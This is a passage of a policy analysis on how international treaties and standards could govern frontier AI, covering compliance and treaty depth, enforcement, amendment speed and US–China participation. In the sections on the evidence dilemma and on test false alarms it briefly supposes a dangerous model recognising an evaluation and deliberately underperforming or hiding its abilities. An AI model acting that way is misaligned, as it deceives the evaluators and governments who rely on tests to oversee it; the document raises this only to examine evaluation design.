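Another weakness of the review is that a z-statistic grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. If a treaty cuts pollution by 2% and the standard error is 1%, the z-statistic is 2. With four times as much data, the standard error would typically halve, and the same cut would have a z-statistic of 4. Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may have studied some treaties too little. A treaty meant to prevent rare disasters, as an AI treaty might be, is especially hard to assess this way.

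The main difficulty in measuring a treaty's effects is that governments choose which treaties to join, so members differ from non-members in ways that are hard to correct for. Results for the same treaty can also depend on the method. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites an earlier analysis by the political scientist Beth Simmons, which linked ratification of the convention to slightly higher measles vaccination but not to higher coverage with another routine vaccine.

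The finding on enforcement has the same problem, since governments also choose which treaties get penalties. They may accept penalties mainly where they already mean to comply. However, the researchers' published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, specified the comparison by enforcement mechanism in advance, so they did not choose it after seeing the results.

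### What a good compliance record can hide

Many scholars of international law were more optimistic in the 1990s, because governments seemed to keep most of their promises without the threat of punishment. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that breaches come mostly from vague texts, weak administrations and unforeseen economic or social change. Clearer rules, technical help and more openness would then be the remedy. If they are right, an AI treaty would have little need for penalties.

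Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that governments choose what to promise. They compared treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before if it switches to easier music, so counting mistakes doesn't show whether rehearsals matter. Judging a treaty requires knowing its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

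A treaty's compliance rate does not measure how much the treaty changes what governments do. Suppose ten governments join a treaty that requires an outside test before each frontier release. Nine already had such a law, and the tenth passes one because of the treaty. Compliance is 100%, but only one government changed its behaviour. A second treaty requires a public institute to examine each model's inner workings. Two of its ten members already did this, five start because of the treaty, and three do not comply. Compliance is 70%, but the treaty changed the behaviour of five governments.

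Downs and colleagues also explain why deeper agreements need larger penalties. Suppose a government gains *g* in the period when it cheats, then loses *l* in each period that the other side punishes it by also abandoning the treaty. If each period counts for 95% as much as the one before, the total loss from a two-period punishment is 0.95*l* + 0.95<sup>2</sup>*l*, or about 1.85*l*. The total loss from a permanent punishment is 0.95*l* ÷ 0.05, or 19*l*. The government benefits from cheating whenever *g* is larger than the total loss.

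In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, a two-period punishment is enough to deter cheating. As the agreed cut gets larger, *g* rises faster than *l*, and even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than 37.19%. A testing treaty would face the same difficulty, since a developer's home government has more to gain from skipping a test that might block a release than from skipping a report.

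The historical record partly supports doubts that binding agreements change what governments do. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building, so neither gave up much. The naval treaty the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s was far more ambitious, and several of them cheated. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%.

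Oil tankers offer a more hopeful case. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost its operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine, and compliance became almost perfect. The penalty was probably not the only reason, because an inspector can check a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean.

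A weakness of the selection argument is that it is hard to refute, because when governments keep a demanding promise, a sceptic can always say that they would have acted anyway. Downs and colleagues come close to this when discussing the nuclear cuts around the end of the Cold War. Those cuts were deep and had no enforcement provisions, but Downs and colleagues partly attribute them to the Soviet Union's collapse. They also class the early Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. They concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

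Some researchers have tried to work out whether agreements change what governments do or are mostly joined by governments that would have complied anyway. In 2000 Simmons found that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein pointed out in 2005 that the Fund encouraged governments to accept the rule only once they were ready to comply. When she allowed for this, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then used a different method, comparing otherwise similar governments, and still found an effect. So governments' readiness to comply before joining can explain much of a good record, but probably not all of it in this case.

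Selection matters for AI because governments that join an agreement they already support can later change their minds. Think Global Health's *The Case Against a Pandemic Treaty* argues that the revised International Health Regulations of 2005, which set binding rules for how governments handle disease outbreaks, reflected a commitment governments already had. Critics accused many governments of breaking treaties during COVID-19, after the political conditions behind the reform had faded. A government that signed a testing treaty because it already favoured testing might also break it if it came to see AI as a race.

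### How obligations can work without penalties

OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?* agrees with the legal scholar Eric Posner that governments often violate human-rights treaties and that other states rarely enforce them, but argues that this does not make the treaties useless. A treaty that reduced cases of torture from 100 to 70 would have a terrible compliance record, but it would have prevented 30 cases.

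A treaty can help a government defend its regulations against legal claims. The tobacco company Philip Morris brought an investment claim against Uruguay over its cigarette packaging rules, which included health warnings covering 80% of the pack. An international tribunal ruled for Uruguay in 2016. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* says the World Health Organization's tobacco convention was of "paramount importance" in defending the rules. A small country that required outside tests of foreign AI models could face a similar claim, and a testing treaty would help show that its requirement was legitimate.

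Domestic courts can also hold a government to a treaty if national law lets them apply it and the text is precise enough. But the government has to obey its courts, so this works best in countries where ministers already face scrutiny.

A treaty may also change what governments expect of one another. In the assurance game described earlier, each government's confidence that the other will stay strict could be enough to keep both strict. Chayes and Chayes may well be right about problems of that kind, and Downs and colleagues about problems where a government can gain by cheating. The two schools disagree largely about which kind is more common.

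Reciprocity can also hold states to a bargain, but *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* explains that it fails for human rights. A state whose companies are seized abroad can seize the other state's companies in return, but no state would torture its own citizens to make another stop torturing. Frontier AI lies between these cases. A government could respond to another's lax testing by dropping its own tests, but this would expose its own people to more dangerous models. Shutting the other country's untested models out of its market would be more sensible.

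### Demanding more or including more governments

The total effect of an agreement depends roughly on its depth, the number of governments that join and the share that comply. If 50 governments accept a duty that would improve safety by 1 unit each, and 90% comply, the total is 45 units. If only ten accept a duty worth 10 units each, and 70% comply, the total is 70. This example counts all governments equally, but for a rule on how companies train frontier models, one government that hosts a leading developer may matter more than 40 that host none.

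Raising one of these three factors often lowers another. LSE's *Is a pandemic treaty really the solution to the problems we face* (2021) predicted that if a pandemic treaty were more ambitious, some states would ratify it but fail to comply, and others would not sign. Downs and colleagues suggest limiting membership to states that won't have to cheat often, so they can set and enforce a stricter rule. But they say they don't know whether governments must choose between depth and membership.

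*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the Council of Europe's AI convention placed no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose AI on the eight jurisdictions in its sample that had negotiated or signed it. All eight could comply fully without changing how they treat frontier developers.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 has more than 90 parties, including the countries with the largest nuclear industries. Each party must license its civil nuclear power plants, assess their safety and maintain a regulator. Every three years the parties review one another's reports, in discussions that are largely confidential. The convention has no penalties, because its drafters wanted governments to improve through a shared interest in safety.

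Japan's experience shows how little this may achieve when a government resists. The convention requires an "effective separation" between a country's nuclear regulator and any body that promotes nuclear power. Yet Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted the industry, and it stayed there through four rounds of peer review. Japan created an independent regulator only in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster. An AI treaty that requires "independent" testing could fail in the same way if it lets each government judge whether its own testers are independent.

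After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination, and that governments apply the same goal when improving old ones. Opponents, including the United States, argued that ratification would take years and leave parties with different obligations. A two-thirds majority could have adopted the amendment at a conference in Vienna in February 2015, but it would have bound only the countries that ratified it. The parties instead unanimously adopted a declaration with similar aims but no legal force.

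The EU had already written much the same goal as the Vienna declaration's into a binding directive in July 2014. Its 28 members could do so because they already had common institutions, including a court that can hear cases against a government that fails to comply. The Vienna declaration was not binding, but it reached many more countries and had some use, since governments agreed to report on it in later reviews. Governments would face the same trade-off when deciding whether to negotiate a testing rule among a few like-minded countries or at the UN.

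Nearly 190 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. But the convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has never had a system of inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The two superpowers' behaviour fits the selection argument well. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so its compliance is weak evidence that the convention constrained it. The Soviet Union joined and then, despite a clear ban that bound nearly every country, greatly expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged that the programme had continued.

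Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention and a UN Security Council resolution together already provide a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It says governments would only need to confirm this, but would probably have trouble reaching consensus even on that.

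The talks on autonomous weapons kept the major military powers involved but produced no binding rule. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a text that could ban or limit weapons able to kill without human control. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that, under the consensus rule, governments agreed only to two more years of talks. Africanews quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as regretting that the parties did not even review how they were carrying out the weapons convention under which they met.

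Much the same had happened in December 2021, when the parties sent the issue back to government experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the United States openly preferred a non-binding text. It also described an alternative: willing states could make an agreement among themselves and then press the rest to join.

Such a coalition produced the treaty that banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. It has gained more than 160 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. By going ahead without the largest military powers, the coalition got a far stricter rule than consensus would have allowed, but five members that feared Russia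 eventually decided they could no longer accept it. A strict AI agreement without the main AI powers might lose members for similar reasons.

### Standards that governments obey without a legal obligation

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. In 1988 it agreed its first standard, which required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The Committee's decisions have no legal force, yet more than 100 countries adopted this standard.

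The United States and Britain strongly backed the Basel standard. In 1987 they had announced a joint capital rule and suggested they might apply it to foreign banks operating in New York and London. Japanese banks held relatively little capital and wanted to keep doing business in both cities, so Japan had good reason to accept a common standard. Banks in other countries could reassure lenders and foreign regulators by meeting the standard.

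That pressure is weaker when the most important governments fall behind at the same time. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of its four grades, but the EU faced few consequences and kept some of the disputed rules.

The Committee's next major package, agreed in 2017, had a final start date of January 2023. The United States missed that date, the EU applied most of the package only from 2025, and Britain put off its main changes until 2027. Each could point to the others' delays when its banks complained.

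The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989, recommends measures against money laundering and, since 2001, terrorist financing. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to following its recommendations, although these are not a treaty either. Assessors from other countries examine each jurisdiction's laws and how well they work. The FATF then publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and foreign banks often charge customers from those countries more, check them more closely or stop dealing with them.

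A listing can therefore be expensive. In 2021 two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed governments were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF recommends. A government facing those losses has a stronger reason to act than one that breaks the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

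But governments under this sort of pressure may do only what assessors can easily see. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many still struggled to use them effectively. Governments of countries with AI developers could similarly pass a law requiring testing and then give the testers no money or access.

The pressure also falls unevenly, because banks can avoid a small economy much more easily than the American one. In 2016 FATF assessors gave the United States their lowest rating on making company ownership transparent, but FATF never put the country on a list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from it.

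Without such pressure, voluntary standards can achieve very little. A World Health Organization code discourages rich countries from recruiting health workers from countries short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined four high-income countries four years after governments adopted the code. Most of the people the researchers consulted reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code, and a study three years earlier had found much the same.

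These cases count against the claim that making a rule binding is enough to change what governments do. The Soviet Union broke a binding ban that nobody could check, while many governments rewrote their banking laws to meet a standard they could legally have ignored. What a government stands to lose, and whether others can tell what it has done, seem to matter more than a rule's legal status. A voluntary standard for testing frontier models could therefore achieve more than a treaty with no penalty, if large markets excluded models that failed to meet the standard.

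Legal obligation can still make penalties easier to impose. Unless every member objects, World Trade Organization rules let a government that wins a dispute retaliate with tariffs that would otherwise break its own promises. Downs and colleagues think governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of the 1990s without this stronger enforcement. An AI treaty could likewise let members exclude untested models, which might otherwise violate trade rules. It would also make the penalty more predictable than one that depended on whether banks or foreign ministers cared.

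Few people have worked out which penalties would be practical for frontier AI. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that there is no structured way to judge whether proposed agreements are enforceable. They suggest looking for each proposal's "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. If dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, more people will be able to break the agreement, and penalties that could restrain a few large companies may no longer be enough.

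## How fast each design can change a safety requirement

A penalty is of little use if it enforces a requirement written for models that developers have already replaced. Whether that happens depends on how fast AI capabilities advance and how long governments take to change a rule.

### The pace of AI capabilities

METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, mainly in software engineering and research, by how long a human expert would need to do them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, this length has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months before. At the newer rate, it grows about sixfold in a year. The panel also cites an index of roughly 40 benchmarks, on which the best models have improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

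OpenAI's classifications of its own models are a cruder measure, but they track danger more directly. The company rates a model's cyber capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. It first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. The High rating was a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached that level, in which case the actual gap between the two levels was shorter.

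### Four timelines

| Measure | Start | First effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | Governments promise it, September 2024 | First report, July 2026 | 21 months, with no new duty for developers |
| Council of Europe convention | Drafting begins, 2022 | None by 23 October 2026 | More than four years so far |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | Duties apply, August 2025 | 51 months, and another 12 before enforcement |
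| Nuclear accident notification convention | Decision to draft it, May 1986 | In force, October 1986 | Five months |

The UN panel took 21 months to go from a promise to a preliminary report, and for most of that time it did not yet exist. The UN promised the panel in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 and created it in August 2025 (Onmanorama, 2026). Its members first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and published the preliminary report four months later. The panel can work faster now that it is running. It published its brief on the break-in at Hugging Face about two months after the event.

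The Council of Europe's convention has stalled at ratification. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but its list of parties showed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). It needed four more to take effect, and even if all four had come on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

Portfolio suggests why governments have been slow to ratify. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries and new national rules. It would also activate a conference of the parties that could develop shared expectations about how to apply the text. A government that has only signed can already claim credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty. The EU had an easier task than most because it declared it would apply the convention to private companies through its existing AI Act.

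The AI Act took a long time partly because legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal did not include. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and developers' duties began about 20 months later.

### What made the nuclear convention fast

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) gives the dates of what followed. The agency's board decided on 21 May to have experts draft a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on a text by 15 August. The agency's members adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six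 months after the explosion.

The drafters had a head start. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the convention was based on guidelines for reporting nuclear accidents that the agency had published in 1984 with Soviet help. An IAEA collection of the negotiating documents also includes a working draft. The drafters did not have to create an institution first, because the agency already had a board, a secretariat and a membership that could meet in special session.

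The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) also needed very little support to take effect. It entered into force 30 days after three countries agreed to be bound, and a country that did not need to ratify could bind itself by signature alone. Other countries could apply the convention provisionally, and most of those with working nuclear plants said they would observe it voluntarily in the meantime. But not every country was bound quickly. IAEA records show that Australia signed on the first day but ratified almost a year later.

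Above all, the convention required little of governments. A government must notify other countries "forthwith" of an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and could matter for safety there. It need not change how it builds or runs a reactor. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, and a government may ask others to keep its information confidential. Several countries wanted to cover weapons or smaller accidents, but the conference sent their proposals to the agency's board for later discussion. Hans Blix, who headed the agency, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". Governments also hoped that the convention would restore public confidence in nuclear power, so for most of them the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

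Agreements that required more of governments took much longer to enter into force. A second convention, on emergency assistance, was negotiated at the same meetings, but many countries needed legislation before they could join it, and it entered into force four months after the first. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which does set duties for running civil reactors, entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl.

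Governments could plausibly agree to notify one another of serious AI incidents about as quickly as they agreed to do so for nuclear accidents in 1986. The EU, California and New York already have reporting rules that negotiators could borrow from. An agreement to require independent tests would impose costs on companies that governments want to protect, so it would take longer, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety did.

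### One dangerous model, four routes

Suppose a public evaluator finds that a newly released model can break into well-defended networks without human help, an ability experts had already called dangerous. In this example, developers do their own testing, and the proposed new requirement is an independent test before anyone releases another model with similar abilities. The times in the table run from the evaluator's finding to the day developers must comply. They are rough estimates that assume governments want to act.

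| Route | Steps after the finding | Estimated time | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | Four: bill, vote, signature, start date | 12–22 months | California's SB 53 ran from January 2025 to January 2026; New York's RAISE Act runs from March 2025 to January 2027 |
| Advice alone | Six: panel's brief, government's decision, then the four steps of a national law | 14–24 months, or never | The two months the UN panel took over Hugging Face, plus the time for a national law |
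| Treaty needing ratification | Six: decision to negotiate, agreed text, signatures, ratifications, waiting period, national law | 3–5 years | The 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol took 38 months from the decision to negotiate it; the Council of Europe's convention has taken over four years |
| Treaty with simplified amendment | Five: expert review, proposal, vote, notice period, regulators apply the change | 14–26 months | Two months for the review, plus the Montreal Protocol's own intervals |

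The last estimate assumes that the treaty already requires independent tests above some threshold, that the change lowers this threshold, and that national regulators can apply the new one without another law. The ozone rules set one six-month interval before the vote and another after notification. Adding two months for the experts brings the total to 14 months. The parties meet once a year, so a proposal that just misses the deadline could take a year longer.

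A simplified amendment procedure that follows the ozone treaty's timetable is no faster than a single country passing its own law, but every party changes its rules together. If ten countries legislated separately, and each took a random time between 12 and 22 months, the last would finish after about 21 months on average, and in practice some might never pass a law.

Negotiators could also choose a much shorter timetable. The 1986 nuclear convention lets a conference on amendments begin 30 days after the invitations go out. An amendment takes effect 30 days after three countries accept it, and binds only the countries that accept it. If a frontier AI treaty used the same intervals but bound every party after a vote, the estimate would fall to about four months, including the expert review. Governments that fear being outvoted would probably resist this, because they would have little time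 to object or leave.

A national government that already has the necessary powers can act faster still. The American administration restricted public access to Anthropic's Fable model within weeks of its June 2026 order. The European Commission can now order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model without a new law, but the EU took more than five years to create and activate that power.

If METR's trend continued, the length of task that agents can complete would double about three times in 14 months, making it roughly eight times as long. Over four years it would double more than ten times. The trend is not reliable that far ahead, but it suggests that models would be very different by the time a treaty begun in response to one of them took effect.

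### The evidence dilemma

The estimates above start when an evaluator finds the danger, which may be long after it appeared. This delay is part of the UN panel's evidence dilemma, in which good evidence may arrive too late to act on. Yoshua Bengio told reporters that AI capabilities were "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" (Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*).

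The dilemma is worse for AI than for many other technologies because the evidence is both slow to arrive and hard to get, especially evidence of how well a model can act on its own. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the problem "serious but not insurmountable". It points to harder tests in realistic environments, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. These could help evaluators find a danger sooner, but a government would still need time to write a rule.

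Agreeing on a rule in advance removes most of that second delay. Suppose evaluators take three months to detect a new capability and governments take 36 months to negotiate a treaty. If governments wait for the evidence before negotiating, developers face the requirement 39 months after the capability appears. If they have already agreed that such a finding triggers an independent test, developers might face it after four or five months. That is again an estimate. It allows a month or two for a second evaluator to repeat the test and for regulators to notify developers. (The EU's AI Act gives a developer at most two weeks to tell the Commission that a model has met the compute condition for systemic risk.)

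A rule agreed in advance still fails if nobody detects the capability that should trigger it. A dangerous model that recognised a test and deliberately underperformed could be rated below the threshold for as long as evaluators relied on that test.

Governments must also choose the threshold before they have good evidence about it, so part of the dilemma remains. The choice is less risky if crossing the threshold leads only to an outside test, because a mistaken trigger then causes delay and expense rather than the loss of a product. But governments may not agree to anything without a shock. The nuclear convention followed Chernobyl within months, though guidelines had existed since 1984. A threshold rule has to be in place before the disaster it is meant to prevent, when public pressure is weakest. However, no government yet knows whose developer will cross the threshold first, so each has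 less reason to bargain for a particular company.

### When a fast rule fixes the wrong measure

A rule that takes effect automatically needs a measurable trigger, and measures of AI soon go out of date. The best score on FrontierMath, a mathematical reasoning test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the panel. If a government had set 50% as the threshold for exceptional ability, that threshold would soon have stopped identifying exceptional models. A model can also score well because it memorised published answers. The panel recommends evaluating the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, because a model that seems harmless alone may be dangerous with access to certain software.

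Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose five of 100 models have a dangerous capability, and a test detects 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, it would flag four dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so about 70% of the alarms would be false. If each alarm automatically blocked a release, developers would have a strong case against the rule.

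If the tests made independent errors, retesting every model the first test flagged would leave, on average, 3.2 dangerous models and about one harmless model still flagged. But the two tests together would miss 1.8 of the five dangerous models, compared with one for the first test alone. Governments would have to decide whether missing dangerous models or flagging harmless ones worried them more. The errors would probably not be independent, since a model that hid its abilities in one test might do so in the next.

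The 1986 convention shows that a hurried compromise can last. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, and still covers only accidents that could matter for safety in another country. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported a release. Researchers concluded that it had most likely come from the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health, so the government concerned may not have broken the convention by staying silent.

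Governments need to be careful about what a fast rule makes permanent, but that is a poor reason to make every rule slowly. The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act and still based its main threshold on compute, which soon becomes outdated. A frontier AI treaty could keep the duty to allow independent testing in force but let each test expire after, say, 12 months unless evaluators renewed it. To renew a test, they would have to show that it still detected the danger, and a useless test would lapse without new negotiations between governments. If a test expired before evaluators had a replacement, the treaty could keep it as a temporary minimum so that developers still had a requirement to meet.

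## Whether the United States and China would join, and whether compliance could be checked

Even a treaty with well-designed tests would achieve little if the United States and China did not join. Most frontier developers are based in those two countries, and either government could let its companies release models that the treaty's members had never examined.

### Where the models and chips are

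Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers and found roughly 75% of their combined computing power in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are now dated, and they are rough because the catalogue covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and secrecy probably hid some Chinese machines. If they are accurate, a treaty joined by every country except these two would cover about 10% of the catalogued computing power. That would rise to 25% if China also joined, or to 85% if the United States joined instead.

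A limit on training would require the United States and China to give up different things. CNews reported that President Trump told the UN the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there. With a limit, the United States would lose part of that lead. China might welcome a limit on the United States, but the same limit could keep China in second place.

### What each government has done so far

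| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| Vote on the UN panel's members, February 2026 | Against | For |
| Call for Control at its launch, September 2026 | Not signed | Not signed |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Not signed | Not signed |
| Russian draft on the UN panel and Global Dialogue, November 2026 | Against | For |

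In February, the General Assembly approved the UN Scientific Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. The panel still has two American members, but the US vote will make it easier for the administration to dismiss the panel's findings.

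China's votes look more cooperative, but none of the texts it voted for would require a Chinese developer to test anything, and the UN panel cannot prescribe rules. The Call for Control came closer to a binding requirement because it raised the idea of a body that could verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing from the original list, so a government's absence at the launch doesn't prove that it opposed the contents.

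Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2025. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes it as a platform for coordinating policy and building capacity, especially in developing countries. Many governments would find that attractive. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. An organisation offering them training and technology could grow quickly without any foreign inspection of Chinese models.

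China might accept a duty to test more readily than foreign access to the tests. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required a security assessment before companies offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The state controls these assessments, which deal heavily with political content. Chinese officials could probably add tests for dangerous capabilities to them more easily than they could let American evaluators check the results.

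The US administration rejects international control of AI in principle and wants each country to legislate for itself. A later president might not reject it, but two-thirds of the Senate would still have to approve a formal treaty. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, but they would still need many Republican votes to reach two-thirds.

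The UN Security Council can impose legal obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto any resolution that would bind them. At a Council meeting in September, France argued that frontier AI falls within the Council's remit because the technology makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes that meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

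### The November vote on a Russian draft

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, voted on a Russian draft about supporting the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The 13-point draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing non-military uses of AI and says that governments must protect human rights throughout an AI system's life. It calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a few companies and states monopolising it.

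The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian officials and news outlets counted 42 abstentions. Normally the UN's figure should be preferred, but EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions in a separate vote on trade in the same session, so it may have confused the two.

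Opponents gave several reasons, none of them a defence of lax safety rules:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it.
- Britain said the text lacked consensus.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

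Some governments that did not oppose the draft also had reservations. Mexico voted for it but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the next Dialogue.

The vote is therefore a poor guide to which countries would accept safety requirements. Norway, which helped launch the Call for Control, voted against the draft. China, which had not signed the Call at its launch, voted for it, as did India and Brazil, according to the Russian news agency TASS. Countries divided more over Russia's sponsorship, access to technology and UN procedure than over testing.

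The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December. The plenary rarely reverses a committee's decision, because the same states sit in both bodies. The resolution would not oblige any government to regulate developers, but the committee vote could still hurt the panel. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2025) reports that the Assembly created the panel by consensus. The Assembly must soon decide whether to keep it. Only 79 of 193 members voted for a text meant to support the panel, which may encourage governments to treat the panel as one side's project.

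### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The two governments have made more progress by talking directly. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later.

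Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The leaders did agree to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said the real questions were whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. For example, a stolen model and a market crash caused by AI would concern different officials.

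In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the governments were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This exchange is the part of the dialogue closest to a safety requirement, though neither government has to adopt the other's practices.

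Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He did not say what counted as major or how either side would check compliance. China's state news agency described the agreement more broadly, quoting Xi as saying that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had similarly agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

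The pledge covers military AI, which the UN Scientific Panel's terms exclude. Two rivals can therefore sometimes agree on matters that a universal body has to avoid. But the United States and China have not agreed to require anything of frontier developers.

An incident channel could still be valuable. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure. In the assurance game described earlier, regular and truthful warnings would give each government more reason to expect restraint from the other. A channel that went unanswered in the first serious case would give them less reason to expect it.

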